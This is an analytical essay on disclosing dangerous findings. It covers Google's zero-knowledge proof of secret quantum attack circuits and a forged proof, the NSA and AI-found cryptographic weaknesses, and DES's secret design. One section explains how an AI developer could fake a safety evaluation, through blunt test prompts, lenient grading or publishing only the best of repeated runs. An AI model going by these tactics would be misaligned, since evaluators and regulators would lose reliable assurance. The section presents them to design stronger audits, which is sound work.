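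Google's researchers had previously published such circuits in full. This time they worried that an attacker might use them before the owners of vulnerable systems had replaced their cryptography, which is especially slow for blockchains. They still wanted to publish the size of the threat, because owners who overestimate the computing resources an attack needs may delay the change. But readers could dismiss an unsupported number, and a false alarm could damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. The zero-knowledge proof was meant to support the number without revealing the circuits. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had engaged with the US government about the release, and they urged other research teams to follow its example.

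The proof covers point addition, the step that Shor's method repeats and that accounts for most of its cost. A public program took a secret circuit as its input and did four things:

1. It computed the circuit's SHA-256 hash. Google published the hash, so it could not later substitute a different circuit.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 test inputs. Google could not simply pick inputs that the circuit handled well, because any change to the circuit would also change the tests.
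3. It simulated the circuit on each input and checked the answer. An ordinary computer can do this because the circuits use only a restricted set of quantum operations.
4. It checked the circuit's size. One circuit could use at most 1,175 qubits and an average of 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates.

The proof shows that the program ran to the end and every check succeeded. Readers can work out the rest from public formulas. A full attack needs 28 point additions, each with about 197,000 extra gates for table lookups. For the first circuit, that comes to 2,897,000 Toffoli gates per addition and about 81 million in total, which is within the announced 90 million.

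A circuit can pass all 9,024 tests and still be wrong on some inputs. If it gives the wrong answer on a fraction *e* of inputs, its chance of passing every test is (1 − *e*)⁹⁰²⁴.

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing all 9,024 tests |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 10³⁹ |
| 0.1% | About 0.01%, or 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

If a faulty circuit has a 1 in 8,300 chance of passing, a cheat could make trivial changes to it, get new tests each time and stop when one version passes. That would take about 8,300 attempts on average, which is feasible, whereas 10³⁹ attempts would not be. Babbush and colleagues claim only that their circuits are right on at least 99% of inputs. They argue that this is enough because errors on 1% of inputs would make Shor's method fail at most 1% of the time.

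In *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*, the security consultancy Symbolic Software says that the unproved step from one point addition to a complete attack relies on well-established techniques, but also on unstated assumptions about how errors build up over 28 additions. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits assumes low error rates that nobody has achieved on such a large machine. Outsiders could verify the claim Google chose to make, but could not check the rest of the design for mistakes or possible improvements. The consultancy still advised clients to build new systems with post-quantum cryptography, because they would lose far less by moving too early than too late.

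### A forged proof

In mid-April the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an apparently better circuit. The circuit had 1,164 qubits, about half as many operations as Google's circuits and no Toffoli gates. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, even though no real circuit could do the job without Toffoli gates.

Keegan Ryan and his colleagues at Trail of Bits had found bugs in the program that inspected the circuits, rather than made a quantum breakthrough. The program did not check that its secret input was in the right format, so Ryan could give some operations an invalid code number. The program then performed a Toffoli gate without counting it. A second bug let one qubit serve as both the input and the output of an operation, which reset the qubit to zero. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so no quantum computer could have run the resulting circuit.

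Google fixed the program, and a 15 April revision of the paper notes the patch. The secret circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits says the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. But checking the original proof could not rule out a forgery, because the forged proof was cryptographically indistinguishable from a real one.

Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs still require trust, but in programming languages, compilers and proof systems rather than in scientific experts. The company credits its discovery of the bugs to Google's decision to publish the simulator with thorough instructions. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding them if Google had kept the checking program secret too.

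### Two months of secrecy

The circuits' design stayed secret for about two months. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a similar design with open code. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) reports about 1.5% more qubits than Google's circuits and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*, writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but the publication dates don't support this.

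Craig Gidney, one of the Google paper's lead authors, explains in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) how Schrottenloher did it. Multiplication uses the most resources of any part of point addition. Four months before releasing the proofs, Google's researchers had described, in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, a way to multiply in less space. Schrottenloher read their earlier papers and combined the ideas. To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to withhold research that seemed unrelated to them.

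Schrottenloher's work also provided the independent check that Symbolic Software had asked for. Experts could now inspect and improve a complete circuit of about the size Google had claimed. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes an open contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to reduce the product of the number of qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates. The best entry on 26 July scored about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion, although Long, Pender and colleagues caution that the circuits do not have exactly the same interface. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

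Gidney originally intended to publish the circuits. He accepted the proofs as a compromise after others questioned whether publication was wise, and he did not expect the secret to last the year. By June he had decided that the benefits were negligible: "We should just publish openly." He argued that secrecy attracts attention and that knowing a solution exists makes it easier to find, and both reasons would apply to announcing any withheld result. He also argued that a proof identifies someone who definitely has the secret, whom an attacker could threaten or torture to get it.

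His case is persuasive for these circuits. The main ideas were already in print, a rival needed no rare materials, and nobody had a machine that could run the attack. It is weaker for a finding that someone could use immediately, because even two months might give defenders time to repair a flaw. But defenders would need more than the proof to make the repair. Trail of Bits points out that a zero-knowledge proof can be used to show that a repair is urgent, but that defenders also benefit from the technical details that normally follow an embargo.

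### An agency that reruns the code

A trusted person can do a similar job with much less mathematics. Some researchers at American data centres already rerun one another's analyses for journals. In France, a nonprofit agency called cascad certifies whether others can reproduce a study's results. In HEC Paris' *Launch of the world's first public laboratory dedicated to certifying the reproducibility*, cascad's co-founder Christophe Pérignon says that so few studies can be reproduced mainly because nobody systematically checks the code and data that researchers share, and because many researchers use confidential data that they cannot share.

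Suppose an economist has analysed tax records at CASD, a French enclave for confidential data, and wants to show that her results are genuine. She gives her code to cascad, which certifies reproducibility. Once the authorities responsible for the records agree, cascad runs the code on the original data. CASD says this happens in a different secure environment from the one she used. According to CASD's *Reproducibility Certification*, cascad then checks whether the output matches the tables and figures in her article. Readers get the verdict without seeing the records. CASD counts more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

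Readers have to trust cascad, which sees both the code and the data, but not a complicated proof system. The procedure works for almost any analysis that a computer can repeat. However, the certificate covers only reproducibility. If the economist's code treats monthly wages as annual ones, cascad will get the same wrong table and can correctly certify it as reproducible.

### Checking claims about AI models

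An AI developer could use these tools to support claims about a model whose weights it keeps secret. It would publish a hash of the weights, then prove that the model with that hash gave a certain answer or got a certain score on a test. A regulator could check the claim without receiving the weights.

The main obstacle is the amount of computing. Google's program simulated up to 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion in all. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one short word, and proving a calculation takes far more work than doing it. Specialised proof systems are more efficient. *zkLLM* (Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, 2024) reported a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 runs would take more than ten days on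 the same equipment. Such tools have since advanced, but a thorough safety test may need many thousands of runs on a much larger model.

Attested hardware requires much less computation. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to inspect, then sign a statement identifying the program. Readers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the slowdown is small. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured it at less than 7% for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper chips. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that ran standard tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model inside sealed hardware. Their design hides the weights from the auditor and the test questions from the developer.

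The hardware's protection is weakest against someone who can physically open the machine. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that an attacker could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with recent Intel and AMD chips. An AI developer that wanted to fake a good score might well own the server used for the test. Running the test in a data centre that the developer doesn't control would make such an attack harder.

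Neither method can establish that the developer ran the right test. Google could specify exactly what its circuit had to do, because adding two points on a curve has one correct answer. There is no comparable definition of a safe model. A company could prove that its model refused all 200 dangerous requests in a test, but the proof would be just as valid if the requests were so blunt that any model would refuse them, if the grading program counted partial help as a refusal, or if customers were using a different version of the model.

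The company could also repeat the test and publish only the best result. If an unsafe model had a 10% chance of passing by luck, 20 independent attempts would give it an 88% chance of passing at least once. Hash commitments can prevent some of this. The company commits to the weights, and an outside tester commits to the questions and grading rules, before either sees what the other has chosen. They also agree beforehand to publish the result of a single run. Someone still has to read the questions to judge whether they are any good.

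## Does announcing that a dangerous result exists give most of it away?

Publishing a cryptographic proof reveals that somebody has a result but hides how it works. Gidney thought that knowing the result existed would be enough to help a rival, and a researcher in France published circuits like Google's two months after the proof. How much an announcement gives away depends on what had kept the rival from finding the result.

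### The cost of searching for nothing

Suppose a company is deciding whether to look for a way to do something dangerous. In this invented example, the search costs 1 and success is worth 10. Specialists think there is only a 5% chance that the thing can be done at all, but if it can, the company is sure to find out how. The search would return 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average, half its cost, so the company doesn't start.

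Then a competitor announces that it has succeeded. If the company believes this, its estimate of the chance of feasibility rises to nearly 100%, and the same search has an expected profit of about 9. The announcement has turned a bad bet into a very good one without disclosing any technical detail. The bet breaks even at a 10% chance of feasibility, so a credible rumour could have been enough to justify the search.

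The announcement also changes what a researcher learns from failed attempts. Suppose there are ten equally plausible methods, at most one of which works, and she has tried five without success. If she initially thought there was a 5% chance that any of them worked, the chance that her next attempt works is still only about 0.5%, because each failure is also evidence that no method works. If she knows from the announcement that one of them works, the chance has risen from 10% to 20%, and after nine failures she can be certain that the tenth will work.

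But some rivals would search anyway, and others could not succeed even if they knew it was possible.

| Rival | Expected profit before the announcement | Expected profit after | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts that it can be done (5%) | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Starts searching |
| Already thinks it likely (60%) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 10 − 1 = 9 | Was searching already |
| Doubts it, and has only a 5% chance of succeeding if it is possible | 0.025 − 1 = −0.975 | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | Still doesn't search |
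| Doubts it, and needs materials that bring the cost to 20 | 0.5 − 20 = −19.5 | 10 − 20 = −10 | Still doesn't search |

An announcement can also make others value the result more. A government that values having a new weapon at 10 would not pay 20 for the materials, but it would if learning that its enemy has the weapon raised that value to 50.

### Fission and the Smyth Report

A rival can sometimes learn that a result exists without any announcement. Nuclear fission was one of the most active subjects in physics in 1939, and a review at the start of 1940 covered about a hundred papers on it. American physicists then agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, went to a library in Voronezh to look for foreign responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped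 publishing on the subject. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

Flerov was right, but Soviet intelligence already knew more than he did. In 1941 its agents had obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Flerov's letter therefore shows what a careful reader can infer from silence, but it is poor evidence that silence started the Soviet programme.

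On 6 August 1945 the destruction of Hiroshima showed the world that the bomb worked. Within a week the US government released an official account by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report described the general physics and the main industrial routes to bomb material, but not how to design the weapon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, wanted the report to set a clear limit on what its scientists could discuss. A foreign programme could still learn from it that both enriched uranium and plutonium were worth pursuing, which reduced the risk of spending years on a dead end. The Soviet Union printed tens of thousands of copies in Russian translation.

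Soviet spies supplied far more than Smyth did. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, two months before Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

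Soviet physicists already believed before Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, but their project was small. The bombing made such a weapon more desirable, and two weeks later Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a vast programme. Its pace then depended heavily on finding uranium ore, which no announcement could provide. Most governments have known since 1945 that a bomb is possible, but only nine have one today.

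### Skill that nobody has written down

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words, is also a serious barrier. They interviewed American bomb designers, who said they relied on judgement because their computer programs only approximated an explosion. New designers acquired that judgement over years of working beside experienced ones. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing bombs, the skill could die out even though the documents survived.

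They also pointed out that later programmes generally took longer than the first, even though the scientists in them knew that a bomb was possible. Los Alamos opened in spring 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, even though several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of skill, because wartime America had far more money and people, and Britain also had to build reactors to make its plutonium.

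An American experiment, however, suggests that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier to a finding that exists only on paper or in software. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. They did not have to obtain plutonium or shape explosives, so the experiment does not show how much skill manufacturing would have required.

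### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, is a commercial example. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. It published test scores, disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones, and showed that o1 did better when it had longer to think. It withheld the details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

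On 20 January 2025, just over four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on an American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for o1.

DeepSeek had published work on reinforcement learning for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it resembled the rival in the table who was already searching. It also had capable researchers, a strong base model and a large computing cluster. The announcement of o1 probably made DeepSeek more confident, and OpenAI's hint about reinforcement learning narrowed the search. But many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on grading each step of its reasoning or on searching through branching lines of thought. DeepSeek reported little success with either method and got better results by rewarding correct final answers.

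Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI researcher, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If it did, DeepSeek learned something from the product itself. DeepSeek denied deliberately copying o1 but acknowledged that its training data included web pages with text from OpenAI's models.

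DeepSeek's paper on its method was useful to almost anyone who could train a small model, whereas knowing that o1 existed had mainly helped a few companies that were nearly able to build one like it. Within days of the paper's publication, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, had reproduced part of the result in a tiny model for about $30 of computing.

### A gap in the published mathematics

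In 2026 outsiders drew an inference about AI companies that resembled Flerov's. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two attacks that researchers found with an AI model. One greatly weakened HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and the other worked only on a cut-down version of a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use, so there was little reason to withhold them. According to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026), HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

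When OpenAI released 376 AI-written mathematics papers in October, Birch noticed that none was about cryptography. He suggested that a company whose AI could break important systems would have good reason not to mention it.

How much this gap reveals depends on how many cryptography papers a reader should have expected. If 1% of comparable results normally concerned cryptography, the chance of finding none among 376 would be about 2%. If the normal share were 0.1%, the chance would be 69%, and the gap would reveal almost nothing. Nobody knew the normal share for a collection like this one. Flerov had stronger grounds for his inference because the field he looked at had recently produced many papers and then stopped.

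There was also an innocent explanation. On 28 November, Cook (2026) argued in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* that proving a theorem most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't break any encryption. An attack requires a new idea, which might be harder for AI to produce.

Two days later a leak made the gap look more significant. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Chen, by then OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the article as naming several of the forbidden subjects, which also shows readers where to look. They include integer factorisation and discrete logarithms, the problems behind most of the encryption on the web.

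### What agencies and companies have confirmed

On 2 December, the government confirmed that there was something to find. In a joint statement on the AI companies' discoveries, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the faster move the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

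Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged their separate findings but withheld the methods and dates. They said the weaknesses were in "the underlying mathematics", which ruled out ordinary programming errors. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They moved the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Neither mentioned a pause in research.

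A capable rival probably learned more from these statements than from the absence of papers. A foreign laboratory with a strong model now knew that AI had found real weaknesses in deployed cryptography, that they were mathematical, and that two teams had succeeded separately. The two separate successes made it less likely that the result depended on one person's lucky idea.

### What defenders had to guess

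The NSA also published technical guidance, which experts immediately searched for clues. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two larger ones, but did not list RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than previously thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the agencies had not mentioned a breakthrough in building quantum ones.

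Neither the agencies nor the companies have confirmed this. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the NSA described its list as examples of algorithms that its existing standards did not approve. The smaller curves might have appeared on it without any new discovery. But Valsorda had other clues, including the NSA's sudden acceptance of a transitional design it had previously recommended against.

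*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the views of other experts, who disagreed. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that a widely used 256-bit curve was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

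Some readers connected the warning to the wrong finding. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked it to Anthropic's published papers on post-quantum standards, which the companies later said were unrelated. A reader who believed the two were connected might have hesitated to adopt the standards the government was recommending.

These differences matter to defenders. Suppose a hospital cannot yet install post-quantum cryptography on some of its equipment. If only the smaller curves are weak, switching the equipment to RSA would be a sensible stopgap, as Valsorda suggested. If RSA is weak too, the hospital would pay for a migration that did little good. Soghoian also warned that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down. Naming the affected algorithms would have helped the hospital choose. The vagueness did more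 to confuse ordinary defenders than to hinder the best-equipped attackers, such as foreign intelligence agencies, which employ people who can study NSA guidance as closely as Valsorda did.

Officials may still have had a good reason not to confirm the algorithm. If Valsorda guessed wrong, an attacker who relies on the guess will waste time on the wrong target, and confirmation would remove that uncertainty.

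### What unnamed sources report

The rest of the story comes from journalists citing anonymous sources. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress. They had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei also reported that the talks had been going on since summer and that the administration had asked the companies to pause this research, but he could not establish whether all of them did.

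Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed people, went further. It reported that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic's work on hold since October and Google's at a standstill since November. The NSA was also considering three restrictions:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
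- The agency would get a "first look" at any significant code-breaking result.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

The companies have confirmed only that they are adding the third kind of safeguard. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to its requests for comment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a pause but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work happens and "who sees what when".

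One of Reuters' sources said that under a clearance rule, some of the companies' cryptographers from outside the United States might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. They are also among the people best placed to find mistakes in it.

### Careful disclosure or slower research?

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and that defenders may need time to assess and repair the damage, but distinguished this from slowing the research itself. People trust today's cryptography largely because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and Goldwasser, a cryptographer, saw no way to confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption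 products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not.

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials had a different worry, that China could steal the companies' research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The companies are responsible for their own security. The risk of theft is a stronger reason for caution than the fear of announcing too much, because a thief gets the method as well as the knowledge that one exists, as Fuchs's Soviet contacts did. Careful disclosure doesn't prevent theft. A pause limits how much there is to steal, but protecting what the companies have already found requires better security and fewer people with access.

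A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. One of Reuters' sources said it had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Anthropic had its result by October and those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory could have an equally capable model by January. The laboratory might still choose the wrong problem or lack the computing power. But Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish migrating their own systems until the first half of 2027, and the federal government's deadline is 2030. Secrecy alone is unlikely to last that long against a rival who already knows there is something to find.

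The better course is probably to continue the research with a few people under tight security, and to tell defenders which algorithms to replace first. Stopping the research would make sense if the companies cannot protect the results, but outsiders have no way to judge whether they can.

The NSA may have known about the weaknesses first and kept them secret. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and the agency employs a great many mathematicians. It also kept a similar secret in the 1970s, when it advised on the DES cipher. Soghoian asks whether the agency knew first, but only people with access to classified information can answer.

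## What did the NSA's silence about the DES cipher protect, and what did it cost?

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, became the most widely used civilian cipher. The government published every step of it so that anyone could build it. But IBM, which designed DES, and the NSA, which advised on it, kept the reasons for the design secret because publishing them would have revealed a powerful way to attack ciphers. The secret lasted about 16 years, and enough has come out since to judge what keeping it achieved.

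### How DES scrambles a message

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and a central computer. A thief who tapped the line could otherwise record a message authorising a payout and send it again and again. IBM's work on this problem led to DES, which encrypts 64 bits (zeros and ones) at a time with a secret key of 56 bits. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and goes through 16 rounds of the same steps:

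1. It stretches one half from 32 bits to 48 by copying some of them.
2. It combines these with 48 bits taken from the key, flipping a data bit wherever the key has a 1.
3. It cuts the result into eight groups of six bits and looks up each group in its own table, which gives back four bits.
4. It shuffles the resulting 32 bits, uses them to flip bits in the other half, and swaps the halves.

Cryptographers call the eight tables S-boxes, short for substitution boxes. The other steps only copy, move or flip bits, and an attacker could use simple equations to break a cipher made entirely of such steps. The security of DES therefore depends heavily on the S-boxes. The standard listed all 512 of their entries but did not explain how IBM had chosen them.

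### Following a difference through the cipher

The secret attack, differential cryptanalysis, compares the encryptions of two messages whose difference the attacker has chosen. The difference between two strings of bits is the set of positions where they disagree, so 010 and 011 differ by 001. The key flips the same bits in both strings, which leaves the difference unchanged. An attacker can therefore know the difference between two inputs to an S-box without knowing the inputs themselves.

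This toy S-box turns three bits into two. The table lists every pair of inputs that differ by 001.

| Inputs to the S-box | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 001 | 00 and 11 | 11 |
| 010 and 011 | 01 and 10 | 11 |
| 100 and 101 | 10 and 01 | 11 |
| 110 and 111 | 11 and 10 | 01 |

If the S-box were perfectly even, each of the four possible output differences would appear once. Instead, 11 appears three times and 01 once.

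An attacker can use the rare difference to find the key. Suppose the attacker submits 010 and 011, the cipher combines each with a secret three-bit key, and the outputs differ by 01. Only the last row gives that difference, so combining 010 with the key must have produced either 110 or 111. That leaves two of the eight possible keys, 100 and 101. The attacker then submits 110 and 010. The outputs would differ by 10 if the key were 100 and be identical if it were 101.

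The common difference helps the attacker get through many rounds. The attacker can't see the intermediate results, but can guess that the difference leaving this S-box will be 11 and work out where it goes next. Three such guesses in a row would all be right about 42% of the time. The odds shrink with each further guess, so an attack on a long cipher needs a great many pairs before one follows the predicted path all the way.

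The real S-boxes are uneven too. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives the example of an input difference for which 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference. An even table would have only two. Don Coppersmith belonged to the IBM team, and his paper sets out the rules it followed:

- For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs may share an output difference. Each S-box on the attacker's path therefore cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less.
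- Changing one input bit must change at least two output bits, and the shuffle must send an S-box's four output bits to different S-boxes in the next round. Small differences therefore spread quickly.
- An extra rule weakens the attacker's most promising path, which runs through three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round.

With these rules in place, that path works about once in 234 attempts for every two rounds. The eventual attack on DES required six such stages to succeed in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts (234⁶).

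### Suspicions of a back door

The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, invited designs for a standard cipher in 1973 and again in 1974, and asked the NSA to help evaluate them. Coppersmith writes that IBM's team already knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team withheld its design rules because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened America's advantage in cryptography.

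Outsiders knew only that an agency whose job included reading other people's messages had advised on a cipher full of unexplained numbers. Many suspected a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read the traffic. The bureau held a workshop on the mathematics of DES on 21 and 22 September 1976, which Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote up. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), participants concluded that the algorithm was sound but complained that they could not assess it fully without all of IBM's design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss publicly, so outsiders still could not tell whether the secret was a strength or a weakness in the cipher.

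The committee's staff investigated the allegations by interviewing scientists and officials and examining more than 200 pages of documents. The study was classified, but the committee published a four-page unclassified summary in April 1978. It found that IBM had invented the algorithm and made all the important decisions, and that the NSA "did not tamper with the design". The agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key would be enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, though the summary does not explain how.

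Later evidence supports the finding on tampering. But a sceptic in 1978 could not check it, because the NSA would presumably have vouched for a sabotaged cipher too. Trusted outsiders could have read the design rules and reported whether they made DES stronger, much as a panel later examined Skipjack, another cipher with a secret design.

### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA also worried about what outsiders might publish next. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein 1982), an appendix to the Corson report, describes how the agency and outside researchers came into conflict. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but professors presented some of their students'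 papers so that their universities would support them. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret, then withdrew the order after protests.

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education convened a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the agency would promptly return them with any proposed cuts or delays, explained "to the extent feasible". An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's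 science adviser. Neither authors nor journals had to comply. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step to a compulsory one.

Accounts of the scheme's results conflict. Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security implications in two, and that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, concluded that the scheme had failed, and quoted the journalist James Bamford's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Both could be partly right, because a few cooperative institutions could have supplied most of the papers while everyone else stayed away. Forty-six papers was a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology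 already sent the NSA all its cryptography research. Neither account includes a count of the papers that the NSA never saw.

The agency itself worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, and it expected that risk to grow as more researchers entered the field. Its reported request in 2026 for a "first look" at AI companies' code-breaking results addresses much the same worry. The scheme would also have put the NSA in an awkward position if someone had submitted a paper on differential cryptanalysis, because by objecting it would have revealed to the author that the attack was important.

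### Rediscovery

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988 at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, where the NSA's arrangement with American universities gave the agency little influence. At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened, eight-round DES without revealing how it worked. Biham and Shamir then published the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) and showed that it was faster than trying every key against versions of DES with up to 15 rounds, one fewer than the real cipher.

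*Differential Cryptanalysis of the Full 16-round DES* overcame the last round. The attack needs about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen texts, which are messages the attacker selects and gets the target machine to encrypt. They total more than a million gigabytes, and a machine encrypting one megabyte a second would take over 35 years to get through them. DES has 2⁵⁶ possible keys, about 500 times as many, but Coppersmith calls a direct comparison misleading because an attacker can try keys on a private computer, while the victim's computer has to encrypt every chosen text.

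In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) also attacked altered versions of the cipher to see how much the design mattered.

| Version of DES | Chosen texts needed |
|---|---|
| As published | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion |
| S-boxes made from random permutations | 2⁴⁴ to 2⁴⁸ |
| The real S-boxes in a particular different order | 2³⁸, or about 275 billion |
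| One S-box entry changed | 2³³, or about 9 billion |
| S-boxes with even difference tables | 2²⁶, or about 67 million |
| Completely random S-boxes | 2²¹, or about 2 million |

Changing one of the 512 entries can reduce the work the attack requires by a factor of about 16,000. But every real S-box has four rows, each containing the numbers 0 to 15 exactly once, and the table's second row shows that S-boxes sharing only this feature resist the attack nearly as well as IBM's. Much of the protection therefore came from a pattern that anyone could see in the published S-boxes, though outsiders didn't know what it was for.

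Even researchers who knew about the attack could get the defence wrong. Several proposed the seemingly obvious fix, S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables. But such an S-box sometimes gives the same output for two inputs that differ only in bits no other S-box receives. The difference then disappears, and the attacker gets through the next round with certainty. IBM's rules prevented this, and publishing them would have helped other designers avoid the mistake.

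Shortly before the book went to press, Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known about the attack since 1974. Coppersmith had a personal stake in DES's reputation, but readers can check his rules against tables published in the 1970s. Whether the designers knew of anything worse can't be checked this way, and Coppersmith refused to answer when Biham and Shamir asked if this was the strongest attack on DES his team knew of.

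### What the designers missed

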